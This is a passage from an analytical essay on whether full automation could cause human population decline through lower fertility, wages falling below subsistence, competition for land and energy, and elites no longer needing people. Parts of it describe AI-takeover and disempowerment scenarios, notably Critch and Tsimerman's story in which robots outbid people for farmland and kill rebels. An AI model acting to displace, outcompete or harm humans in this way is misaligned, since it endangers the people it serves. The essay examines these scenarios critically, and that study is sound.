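Full automation would also remove some of the obstacles to having children. Parents would have more time, machines could do much of the housework and childcare, and parents would no longer have to balance a career with raising children. They would also have money if the owners of the machines shared the proceeds, but otherwise many people might have no livelihood.

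Past evidence on these points is indirect. The coal and fracking booms suggest that families with more money have more children, but that money came from men's work, and an income paid to everybody might have a different effect. Household appliances helped American women take paid jobs between 1930 and 1950, but paid work would not be an option in a fully automated economy. Better medical care for mothers and infants made it easier to combine work and motherhood, and according to research that Anelli and colleagues cite, it raised both fertility and women's employment. Future fertility medicine might do the same for women who want children in their forties or later.

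Longer lives would barely slow the decline unless people could also have children during the extra years.

Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, expects being human to pay better as people become scarcer and AI systems more numerous. He assumes that many jobs, such as entrepreneur, entertainer and politician, will still need people. That would undermine Kak's claim that children would be born to be unemployed. Higher pay might not lead to more births, though, because well-paid people give up more income when they take time off to raise a family.

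### How much automation could add

Births are already falling for reasons that don't depend on advanced AI. Fernández-Villaverde ranks changing social norms, probably spread by phones and social media, as the first cause, followed by the growth of service jobs that women can easily take and the costs of education and housing. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner is wary of panics about population but can't think of a reason these pressures would fade.

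Even if fertility worldwide fell to Europe's present rate of 1.5 children per woman, automation would have to lower it by a further fifth, to 1.2, and keep it there for the population to fall to Kak's 100 million. No study of automation has found an effect that large. The American study found that robots had no effect on overall fertility, and even the disputed estimates of the iPhone's effect on births are mostly well below 10%.

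Even a small effect would matter if it lasted. A permanent 5% reduction in the birth rate would leave about a third fewer people after eight generations than there would otherwise be (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). So automation could plausibly make a long decline noticeably steeper. But nobody can yet say with confidence that full automation would reduce births at all, since the studies come from economies where most adults still worked, and the opposing effects may be just as strong.

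### Birth control by the state

Governments have tried to reduce births, most forcefully in China and India. China's fertility fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, during a state campaign for later marriage and smaller families. Most of that fall came before the stricter one-child policy. In India, the government sterilised about eight million people in one year during the Emergency of 1975–77, many of them under pressure, and voters removed that government at the next election. India's fertility has since fallen to about 2.0 without a campaign on that scale.

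It is hard to tell how much such policies achieved. In Shanghai, fertility among registered residents fell from 1.23 in 1979 to 0.64 in 2003. But Basten and colleagues note that fertility also fell below 1.3 in Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, none of which had a one-child rule. By 2008 most young couples in Shanghai could legally have two children, yet residents in a government survey said they intended to have 1.07 on average, though some may have given the answer they thought officials wanted. The policy may have changed what people regarded as a normal family, or city life might have done so anyway. Spears and colleagues think population control in general has often "done considerable harm while achieving little".

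Even a successful campaign to reduce births would shrink the population slowly. Bradshaw and Brook (2014) simulated worldwide one-child policies, along with catastrophes that killed large numbers of people, and still found 5–10 billion people likely in 2100. A harsher regime could reduce the population further. In the lowest scenario that Basten and colleagues calculated, with 0.75 children per woman everywhere by 2050, the population falls to 3.6 billion in 2100 and 150 million in 2200. That would be a collapse, but every large country would have to take part and keep births that low for generations.

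Automation could make such a policy easier to enforce. The one-child policy depended on local officials, and Sumner quotes the demographer Stuart Gietel-Basten as saying that many parents did not register second daughters and that officials often ignored this. An automated system that tracked pregnancies and medical records would be harder to evade. Persuasion might work better than force. Kak predicts that governments and technology companies will use AI to make certain ideas disreputable. If phones did spread the preference for small families, whoever controls what people see on them might be able to strengthen that preference. There is no evidence that anyone is attempting this.

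Automation may first reduce governments' interest in raising birth rates. Many countries with low birth rates now pay people to have children because they expect to need workers and taxpayers. A government that got its revenue from machines could stop paying. This would probably have little effect on births, since the payments have done little to change how many children people have over their lives.

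## When people can no longer earn a living

Most adults live on wages, their own or someone else's. Machines that did every job more cheaply could push wages below what a person needs to stay alive, even if the economy produced far more than it does today. Economists disagree about whether full automation would do this. If it did, people would depend on other income to survive.

### How wages can fall while output soars

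Suppose an economy makes everything from land and workers according to this formula, a standard type that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

*output = productivity × land^0.3 × workers^0.7*

Productivity stands for the level of technology, and land stands for anything useful that nobody can make more of. Machines that can do any job count as workers. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one extra worker adds to output, which here is:

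*wage = 0.7 × productivity × (land ÷ workers)^0.3*

The wage therefore depends on how much land there is per worker. If machines increase the number of workers a hundredfold, output rises 25-fold, but the wage falls to about a quarter of its old level (100^−0.3 ≈ 0.25). Productivity has to quadruple to restore the wage. The table gives each result as a multiple of its starting value.

| Workers | Productivity | Output | Wage | Rent per hectare |
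|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 100 | 4 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 251 | 2.5 | 251 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2,520 | 0.25 | 2,520 |

Landowners receive 30% of output throughout, so rent rises as fast as output. When productivity quadruples, a day's wage buys as many goods as before but only a hundredth as much land.

Most people in rich countries would still earn enough to survive if wages fell to a quarter of their current level, but workers in poor countries would be in danger much sooner. Suppose bare survival costs $3 a day and productivity doesn't grow. Someone who earns $6 a day would fall to that level after a tenfold increase in the number of workers, while someone who earns $100 a day would fall to it only after an increase of about 120,000-fold.

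The cost of machines also limits what a person can charge. Owners will keep building machines as long as each one earns more than it costs to buy and run, so the wage eventually falls to the machine's cost. If a machine can do a day's human work for $20, no employer who cares only about the result will pay a person more than $20. When the machine's cost drops to $2, so does the most a person can earn. In this case, better technology makes each worker more valuable only for a while, because owners respond by building more machines until the wage falls back to what a machine costs.

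### Barnett's forecast

The researcher Matthew Barnett made this case in January 2025 in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett guesses that wages have roughly a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100.

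Barnett argues that, in the short run, machines may multiply faster than the factories, roads and other equipment that make workers productive. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. AI might also speed up invention enough to keep wages steady or raise them, perhaps for many years. But invention has to slow eventually. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, each new machine leaves less land and energy per worker, and wages fall.

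Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth held wages near subsistence in much the same way, but wages could not stay below that level for long because labour became scarcer when workers starved. In a fully automated economy, machines would make up nearly all of the workforce, so a famine would barely shrink it and wages would stay low. The new floor for wages would be the cost of keeping a machine running, and Barnett expects machines eventually to need less energy than people for the same work.

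Technology may not reach its limits for centuries or more, so those limits can't support a forecast for the next 20 years. The one-in-three figure must depend instead on machines multiplying faster than other equipment, and Barnett admits that AI could help build the other equipment too. Both probabilities are personal guesses, not results of the model. They already allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to deal with people, and distrust of AI managers.

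In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. It may still be correct, but it depends on people having such income.

### How scarce land and energy become

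Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, reached a similar result seven years before Barnett and were more explicit about what it depends on. In their model, a machine can replace a worker perfectly. Adding a machine lowers wages in the short run, and the owners of capital (buildings and equipment) gain exactly what existing workers lose. If capital can grow as fast as the number of machines, wages later return to their old level, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. If land or another necessary resource is fixed, wages fall permanently and the owners of that resource receive the gains. Even workers whose wages hold steady can become worse off if richer people outbid them for housing.

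A wage below the cost of living would also cause unemployment, since employers can't get useful work from people too hungry to do it.

Korinek and Stiglitz then imagine AI systems that nobody owns and that compete with people for resources. They call this the return of Malthus, after Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued in 1798 that limited resources keep human numbers down. People need food and housing to reproduce, while AI systems need energy and silicon. Technology keeps making AI systems cheaper to produce but hardly changes what it takes to produce more people. At first people benefit, because the AI systems are productive and mostly need materials that people have little use for. Later the AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford enough of either, and the human population declines.

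Korinek and Stiglitz think lost livelihoods could shrink the population over generations without starvation. Births would fall as more and more people decided they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that wages hold up on average. The Yale economist assumes that AI can eventually do any work if it has enough computing power, or compute, and that compute keeps growing. The economy then automates all bottleneck work, meaning tasks such as producing energy that growth depends on. Some less essential work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, may stay with people because compute has better uses. In either case, the most a worker can earn is:

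*highest wage = output from one unit of compute × units of compute needed to replace the worker*

For example, if replacing an accountant took compute that could otherwise produce goods worth $50,000 a year, the accountant could earn up to $50,000. Output per unit of compute does not fall towards zero as compute grows, because only compute and human skill are scarce in the model. Labour's share of income still falls to nearly zero. Restrepo cites estimates that total compute could eventually be at least 10^26 times that of all human brains.

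The proof that wages hold up rests on a thought experiment in which a group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and produces what it did before. These workers would earn their old wages there, so a competitive economy can't pay workers as a whole any less. But workers in particular trades can still lose. The wage for a scarce skill drops when machines become able to do the last task that only people with that skill could do. If better software arrives when compute is already plentiful, these drops will be sudden.

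Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to bid against the AI economy for land and energy. The table shows such a case, in which people can't go back to their old wages because they can't take their old share of the land with them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would rise even if it didn't. But a worker who owns no land wouldn't benefit from higher rents.

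Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also assume that energy will not be the limit, but they are more pessimistic. They expect people to find work only while human labor can compete with machines on price, and they expect that to end eventually.

Two responses to Restrepo give people a larger role. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour persists if machines can never do some essential physical task. It also persists if compute is limited and automating the task stays very expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking what AI systems have done will become the scarce work, so people "will indeed be missed". These are good reasons to think that full automation might come late or never. But they don't show what would happen to wages if it came, because machines would then do both the physical work and the checking.

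The economists therefore disagree mainly about resources. Restrepo's result is plausible if AI systems find new energy and make better use of land as fast as they multiply, while Barnett's is more plausible if they multiply faster than that. Nobody has good evidence about which will happen.

### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. People who doubt that wages could collapse often appeal to this principle, called comparative advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on.

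Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals, while a person can write one report or cook five meals. The machine is better at both, but each meal it cooks means two fewer reports, while each meal the person cooks means only a fifth of a report less. More gets done if the machine writes, the person cooks, and reports are traded for meals.

But the machine could have cooked the person's five meals in six minutes, so nobody will pay more for an hour of the person's work than for six minutes of the machine's. If machine time costs $1 an hour, the person earns at most ten cents an hour, or $1 for a ten-hour day. Barnett also argues in the Epoch AI essay that someone can always find a job by accepting a low enough wage, but that the wage may not pay for food.

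How much people can earn depends on the price of machine time. If an hour of it were worth $1,000, the same cook could earn up to $100 an hour. This is how Restrepo can expect machines to do all essential work and people to be well paid.

### Labour's share of income today

Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero both in Restrepo's model, where wages hold up, and in models where wages collapse. A falling share could therefore be an early sign of full automation, but it is a poor guide to wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* reported in 2025 that labour had received about 60% of US output for over a century, so this sign had not appeared by then.

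A smaller labour share of output doesn't have to mean lower pay. If the share halved while output per person doubled, average pay would stay the same. The share also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker competition between companies. Even a share of half would be very far from full automation. In the first row of the table, where people make up only 1% of workers, their wages are 0.7% of output.

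Rising wages would not be very reassuring either. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a simplified scenario in which wages grow for a time as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Human labor is valuable while some tasks still require it, but it can lose that value quickly.

### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States kept growing for decades after the railways arrived. *You are not a horse*, by the economist Brian Albrecht, reports 4.3 million horses in 1840, and *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920. Then cars and tractors took over their work, and the number fell to 14.5 million in 1940 and 7.8 million in 1950. The 1959 farm census in USDA's *Horses and Mules* counted just under three million, 89% fewer than in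 1920. The same percentage fall in today's human population would leave fewer than a billion people alive.

An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) attributes the decline to an additional horse no longer being worth the cost of its feed and care. A human wage below subsistence would similarly mean that a worker's labor was worth less than the cost of keeping the worker alive.

Owners bred fewer horses and sold many of those they had for slaughter. Between 1948 and 1958, the number killed for animal food, mostly for cats and dogs, equalled about 40% of the fall in the number of horses on farms. The comparison with people is weakest here, because owners bred horses for work and the population shrank once they no longer wanted that work done by horses, whereas people have children for their own reasons and employers don't decide how many.

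Horses also did basically one job, while people do thousands, which has protected human workers so far. *Learning more from horse employment history* points out that US unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has generally been far lower since, despite Leontief's warning. Full automation would remove this protection, because machines could do all of those jobs.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, stress that people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. Alaskans voted two to one to set up a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2014 the dividend was $1,884, or about $5 a day. Nobody could live on that in Alaska, but it shows that voters can give themselves a share of income that takes little labour to produce.

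These advantages are unevenly shared and might not last. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. Many people live in countries without free elections, and a revolt is much less likely to succeed against an army of machines.

The American horse population later recovered to about ten million, according to *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007), and people keep many of these horses for riding. Animals with little economic use can evidently survive in large numbers if their owners like having them, but the owners decide how many there will be.

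### Competition for land and energy

People need farmland, water and energy to stay alive. Machines could use some of the same resources, and AI systems might outbid people for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how people's share of all spending might fall so low that companies stop maintaining the supply chains for human goods. Consumer spending is now about 70% of US output, so few companies can ignore it. Things that mainly need computing, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could become very cheap while food became expensive.

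Fuel for cars already competes with food for farmland, since roughly a third of American maize goes into ethanol. This has not caused a famine in America, where food is a small part of most budgets, but the same competition is more dangerous for people who spend most of their income on food.

Critch and Tsimerman describe an extreme case in their story of unintentional omnicide. Humanoid robots become common, people befriend them, and some countries grant them legal rights. In 2030, robots begin to join the workforce as legal persons who keep their own earnings. They soon outnumber people as consumers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is harmless to robots also gets worse. People protest, but they no longer have the votes or the money to change anything. Agriculture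 is eventually abandoned worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

Some of the deaths in the story are deliberate, since machines kill the people who rebel. The story also depends as much on politics as on prices. The robots pledge to give their earnings to charity, but nobody spends enough of that money on feeding people. No government protects farmland, although laws against building on it are common today.

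There is an incentive to replace crops with solar panels, because panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity, whereas crops typically store 1% or less as food. But panels can also go in deserts, and if solar farms produce an average of ten watts per square metre, an area equal to about 2% of the world's cropland could supply all the electricity the world now uses. Electricity use would have to grow more than fortyfold before panels needed an area as large as all cropland.

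That would take more than a century at the growth rates of recent decades, but it could happen much sooner if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Growiec and Prettner think growth could rise towards 20–30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing. If electricity use grew that fast, it would increase fortyfold in about 14 to 20 years. Serious competition for land is therefore possible within a few decades, but only if growth far exceeds anything in history. The machines might also get energy from elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people use only a tiny fraction of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and that more is available beyond it.

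### From low wages to deaths

People have starved before because their wages no longer bought enough food. In the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed some two to three million people, landless labourers were among the worst affected because the price of rice rose much faster than their pay. In a fully automated economy, people who couldn't earn a living would starve only if they also had too little property to live on and no government, relative or charity fed them.

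Even a small amount of property could make up for lost wages. In the first row of the table, rents rise 25-fold, so a person who owned a tenth of an average share of the land would have about a quarter more income than before. A person with no land would lose three quarters of their income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. That is about a tenth of the average per person, but many of them own nothing.

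Owners might also sell their land. Korinek and Stiglitz think people may be less patient than AI systems, which could also pay more for land because they would earn more from it. A family that sold its land for a high price and spent the money would have nothing left to live on. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest limiting people's right to sell resources such as land to AI systems and giving people permanent rights to a supply of energy. This would create what they call a human "reservation" in an economy dominated by AI.

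Taxes could support people who own nothing. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that taxing rents would not discourage anything useful, because landowners can't move their land abroad or produce less of it to avoid the tax. In the first row of the table, a tax of about 7% on rents would pay for a grant that restored everyone's income to its old level. The grant would have to rise with the price of food, or it would soon buy too little. The government would also have to remain willing to pay it, which is less certain once it no longer depends on its people's work.

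The problem is harder to solve across borders. Workers in poor countries have the least income beyond what they need to survive, and the machines that replace them may belong to companies abroad. Their own governments would then have little to tax, and the workers can't vote in the countries where the owners live. A large loss of life could begin in poor countries while living standards in rich countries were higher than ever.

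Charity might support people who can no longer earn a living, since an economy 25 times larger could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of its output. Barnett considers both charity and public support promising if AI systems reliably care about human well-being. But people who live on gifts can't make donors keep giving, and donors may not notice a distant shortage in time.

Property, taxes and organised charity all depend on law. Barnett does not rule out people losing their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution, and Korinek and Stiglitz assume in their remedies that AI systems respect human property rights. If the law is still enforced, low wages seem unlikely to kill more than half of humanity, because somebody would have to leave billions of people unfed for years in a world with ample means to feed them. The danger is much greater if whoever controls the machines can ignore courts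 and voters.

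## When rulers no longer depend on the population

Several writers argue that governments and the rich would eventually lose their reason to uphold the laws that protect everyone else. In outline:

1. Governments and elites have needed large numbers of people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. People could therefore threaten to strike, revolt or refuse to fight, and they used that power to win votes, schools and pensions.
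3. Machines that do the work and the fighting take the power away.
4. The protections lapse, because nobody powerful gains from paying for them.

The population shrinks only if people without these protections then die early or have far fewer children. Most of the writers say little about that last step.

### Why elites gave people the vote

During the nineteenth century, most Western countries gave the vote to many more people, and redistribution on an unprecedented scale followed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites accepted this to prevent revolution.

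Elites could have tried to pay the poor off instead. But the poor could threaten revolt only occasionally, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, and once the danger had passed, elites had no reason to keep paying. The vote made a promise of continued redistribution believable because it gave the poor a say over taxes in later years too.

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful revolt would bring a poor family $1,000 a year permanently, and that the elite can offer the family at most $3,000 in a year of unrest. If unrest is possible in only one year in ten, these payments average $300 a year, so the family gains more by revolting. If having the vote is worth $1,200 a year to the family, it prefers the vote to a revolt. The elite also prefers granting the vote if it would lose everything in a revolution.

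The calculation changes if the revolt may fail:

*value of revolting = chance of success × gain from success*

If the elite has an army of machines, a revolt might have a 1% chance of success. Revolting is then worth about $10 a year, or less after counting the punishment for losing, so the elite can prevent a revolt by paying people that amount.

In this theory, people won the vote because they were dangerous, which is different from being useful. Planters on the Caribbean sugar islands, for example, depended completely on enslaved workers, yet for much of the eighteenth century more enslaved people died there than were born. The planters bought replacements from Africa, so they didn't need any particular worker to live long.

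Workers who lose their jobs to automation can no longer strike, but they have more time to protest and less to lose. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, automating offices and factories would not be enough to remove people's bargaining power. Rulers would also have to automate the police and the army, or find some other way to make revolt hopeless.

### Carvalho's worst case

Carvalho describes three processes that could greatly amplify the effects of automation. The first is economic concentration. The US government wants to stay ahead of China, and it needs growth to pay for the pensions and health care it has promised. It therefore exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, helps finance them and guards their secrets. Cheap capital lets these companies buy up their suppliers and customers. They can also wait until a client has dismissed its staff, then raise prices to take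 most of the client's profit. If the companies withdrew their AI, countries that depend on it could face the equivalent of a national strike.

A few people could control such an economy without owning most of it. In one of Carvalho's examples, an investor buys 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim on only 30% of their profits:

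*(0.51 × 100 + 0.51² × 100 + 0.51³ × 100) ÷ 300 ≈ 0.30*

Carvalho thinks extreme concentration became less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable and apparently cheap model that anyone could download. Cheap AI would weaken the leading AI companies but would not make anyone need workers again.

In the second process, rich and poor stop depending on each other. A feudal lord lived off the work of peasants and had obligations to them in return. A factory owner today needs staff and customers. With good enough robots, a rich family could convert its car factory to make household robots, which would grow the family's food and build its houses. The family now pays tax on profits, wages and purchases, but a household that supplied itself would make no transactions to tax. Measured national output could shrink even as the family lived better than before. Carvalho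 expects sympathy to fade as well, because rich and poor would rarely meet.

This picture has two weak points. Governments can tax land and buildings, which owners can't hide even if they live off what their property produces. Robots also need chips, and Carvalho himself says one Taiwanese company makes 92% of the world's advanced processors, using machines that only one Dutch company builds, so a palace could not supply itself for long. A closed group of rich families trading among themselves, which Carvalho mentions in a footnote, is more plausible.

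The third process is a collapse of human skills. In 2023, Google DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode went from beating about half of the people in coding competitions to beating 85%. A student who hears this has less reason to learn programming. If enough students give up, the same system might beat 95% of the next cohort without improving, and companies would then automate more. People also learn skills and work habits from parents, neighbours and colleagues, so the loss could spread. Studies of schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods support the individual steps, but nobody has observed the whole cycle.

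Carvalho follows the same logic "all the way" to an end state in which nearly everyone outside the elite is gone. Carvalho describes this in two sentences, after a passage about people who have retreated into virtual worlds. Carvalho gives mechanisms and some evidence for the concentration of wealth, the weaker incentive to look after people and the loss of skills, but comes closer to assuming that elites would follow their incentives and that the population would be eliminated. Carvalho does not say how people would die, how long it would take or who would be responsible.

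Carvalho offers only one reason, which is that robots might eventually serve the elite using less energy than people need. That explains why an elite would stop hiring people, but not why it would want them gone, unless they also took up land or energy that the elite wanted, or frightened it.

### Related arguments

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more general case that doesn't depend on a selfish elite. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests fairly well because they could not function without human participation. Once machines do the work better, decision-makers come under pressure to use fewer people, and competitors replace those who resist. These pressures reinforce one another. For example, a company that saves money by replacing its staff can spend some of it on lobbying against limits on automation and persuading the public that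 none are needed. Human influence could disappear permanently without any person or AI system planning it.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, puts more weight on competition between states. In the interview with Wiblin, he argues that democracy spread because countries with educated, free citizens had better armies and richer economies. Without that advantage, freedom becomes a burden on the state. A state can tolerate people blocking roads while most of them have to be at work, but perhaps not when 30% or 40% of adults have nothing else to do. If everyone lives on public payments from a fixed budget, each group's gain is another's loss, so citizens have less reason to want their neighbours to have a voice.

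Duvenaud expects ordinary people to live well for a long time before any of this threatens their lives. The danger comes when land or energy runs short and the rest of society begins to resent a family for keeping an acre whose resources could run millions of digital minds. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, but this estimate covers much more than a fall in population. Duvenaud also admits to having no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't live on a small share of the machines' output forever.

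Duvenaud's own historical example suggests a milder outcome. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet captured little of the wealth the Industrial Revolution created. Duvenaud believes the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer. They lost most of their power but did not die out.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources often have poor citizens and bad governments, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that rulers who live on rents (income from something scarce that takes little labour to produce) gain nothing by educating people or keeping them healthy. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI to behave the same way. They add that parents may still want human teachers, but that this won't help if nobody has a reason to fund schools.

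One warning sign would be a rich country's government coming to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Saudi Arabia's depends on oil, because it would then have much less need of its other taxpayers. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil, whereas taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022.

| | Who ends up with power | Why ordinary people lose it | What happens to them |
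|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho | A small human elite | The elite no longer needs their work or fears their unrest | Poverty; at worst, elimination |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Possibly no human at all | Organisations that rely on machines outcompete those that rely on people | Permanent loss of influence, perhaps of basic necessities |
| Duvenaud | Governments at first, later perhaps AI systems | Free societies lose their competitive advantage | Comfort for a long time, then competition with machines for resources |
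| Drago and Laine | States and companies that live on AI | Investing in people no longer pays | Poverty or dependence on charity |

Because of these differences, a stronger democracy could restrain Carvalho's elite but would do less against the process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which even well-meaning governments give way to competitors.

### Oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because their rulers can collect revenue without a productive population. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2024) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the early 1970s, and each spent the following decades under one autocrat. Both had just over $8,000 in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, infant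 mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

Rulers with similar incomes treated their people in opposite ways. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of being overthrown. Oman's rulers fought a rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. To test the idea more widely, they compared countries that faced subversive movements with similar countries that didn't, and found that such threats pushed oil-rich rulers to provide more welfare.

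This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well, but Oman's sultan had to worry about rebels and the loyalty of human soldiers, and a ruler with machines might not have to worry about either. Drago and Laine likewise expect surveillance to expose most plots and cheap drones to defeat most uprisings. They add that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can withdraw them later.

The Gulf monarchies complicate the claim that rulers look after the people they need. Citizens make up about a tenth of the residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and migrants do most of the work. The rulers depend heavily on the migrants' labour but give the citizens far more money and security. Whether people belong to the nation evidently matters a lot to how rulers treat them, and automation would not change who belongs.

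Norway, the usual example of a country that handled oil well, has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and it still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, so its government has always depended on its people's work. Political scientists also dispute whether oil harms democracy at all. Some find no robust relationship, and others attribute the apparent pattern to events specific to the Middle East and North Africa.

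### Armies and the vote

Military technology has probably long affected who holds power. Drago and Laine cite research on the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite had the best weapons and dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to equip large armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more equal. Robot soldiers could reverse this change, because a few owners could field a large army without recruiting anyone.

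Mass armies and voting rights are linked, but only loosely. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, after two years of conscription. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age for the war in Vietnam. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised mass armies in the First World War raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without intending to make them soldiers, and the Soviet Union held no free elections even though it had one of the largest conscript armies in history.

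The decline of mass armies is more informative. Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s, the United States in 1973 and France in 2001. None of them took the vote away from anyone, and all three now spend far more on pensions and health care than they did when they had conscripts. Rights can therefore outlast one of the reasons for granting them. But these governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and they still relied on human soldiers, who can decide a revolution by changing sides, as the Petrograd garrison did in 1917. There is no precedent for rulers who need neither workers nor soldiers.

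### Surveillance

Rulers who want to prevent revolt can watch people more closely instead of making concessions. Carvalho cites two studies by Martin Beraja and colleagues, which found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest in their area, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The purchases also helped the suppliers innovate. China now exports the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

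This is the best evidence that AI already weakens the threat that Acemoglu and Robinson's theory depends on. But it concerns local protests, and larger ones can still succeed. In November 2022, cameras did not prevent people in many Chinese cities from protesting against strict COVID-19 controls. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks, although rising infections may have forced that decision anyway.

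Closer control of a population has not so far gone together with letting it die, so surveillance isn't evidence of neglect either. While China's government was expanding surveillance, it also extended health insurance and pensions, and life expectancy rose. It may have extended these benefits partly because it still needs workers.

### From neglect to a smaller population

Bad government doesn't usually shrink a population. Equatorial Guinea's has more than doubled since the early 1970s despite its terrible record on infant deaths. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples of the resource curse, has a population among the fastest-growing in the world, even though about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. In both countries, high birth rates have more than made up for early deaths.

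Neglect would do more damage where few children are born. Russia already had low fertility when the Soviet Union dissolved, and male life expectancy then dropped by about six years. Between 1992 and 2009, deaths exceeded births by roughly 13 million, about 9% of the population. That was one of the worst peacetime declines of modern times, but it was far from a collapse, since at the same average rate the population would take more than a century to halve.

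An abandoned population could also support itself, like the workers in Restrepo's zone without AGI, if it kept enough land and equipment. A collapse would require something worse than abandonment, such as an elite taking the farmland or cutting off fuel and fertiliser.

The loss of skills could make abandonment more dangerous. A generation that had always relied on machines for farming and medicine might not learn to do without them in time if the owners switched them off. The closest precedent Carvalho offers is colonialism, under which many indigenous societies lost their land and with it the ability to live as they had for thousands of years. The comparison fits the loss of land and skills, but it is a poor guide to how far a population might fall, at least in the Americas, where imported diseases caused much of the decline.

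### Whether institutions, sympathy or rivalry would protect people

Laws and habits have a lot of inertia. Nobody has to decide afresh each year to keep pensions or elections, while abolishing them takes a deliberate effort and usually meets resistance. The reply is that protection has to last indefinitely, and one failure could be permanent if machines make revolt impossible. Suppose a country has a 1% chance each year of losing its democracy for good. Its chance of keeping it for a century is:

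*0.99^100 ≈ 37%*

With a 0.1% chance each year, it would be about 90%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A lot depends on whether people could still reverse a loss of democracy, as they have many times before.

Sympathy might be enough to save the population, because keeping people alive would be so cheap. At $3 a day, supporting 8.3 billion people would cost about $9 trillion a year, which is roughly 8% of present world output but only about 0.3% of output in an economy 25 times as large. The owners of 1% of that economy could pay for it with a third of their income. Most of the elite could therefore be indifferent, as long as a few stayed generous and the rest didn't block the aid.

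Owners might also want customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy in which mass production becomes cheaper per unit as more people buy, so the owners of capital can lose when AI destroys skilled workers' incomes. For example, if a product costs $1 billion to develop and $10 a unit to make, 100 million buyers can have it for $20 each, while 100,000 buyers would have to pay $10,010 each. But owners gain from this only if the customers have their own money. If the owners have to supply the money, they pay for the customers' goods as well as their own, and as a group they gain nothing.

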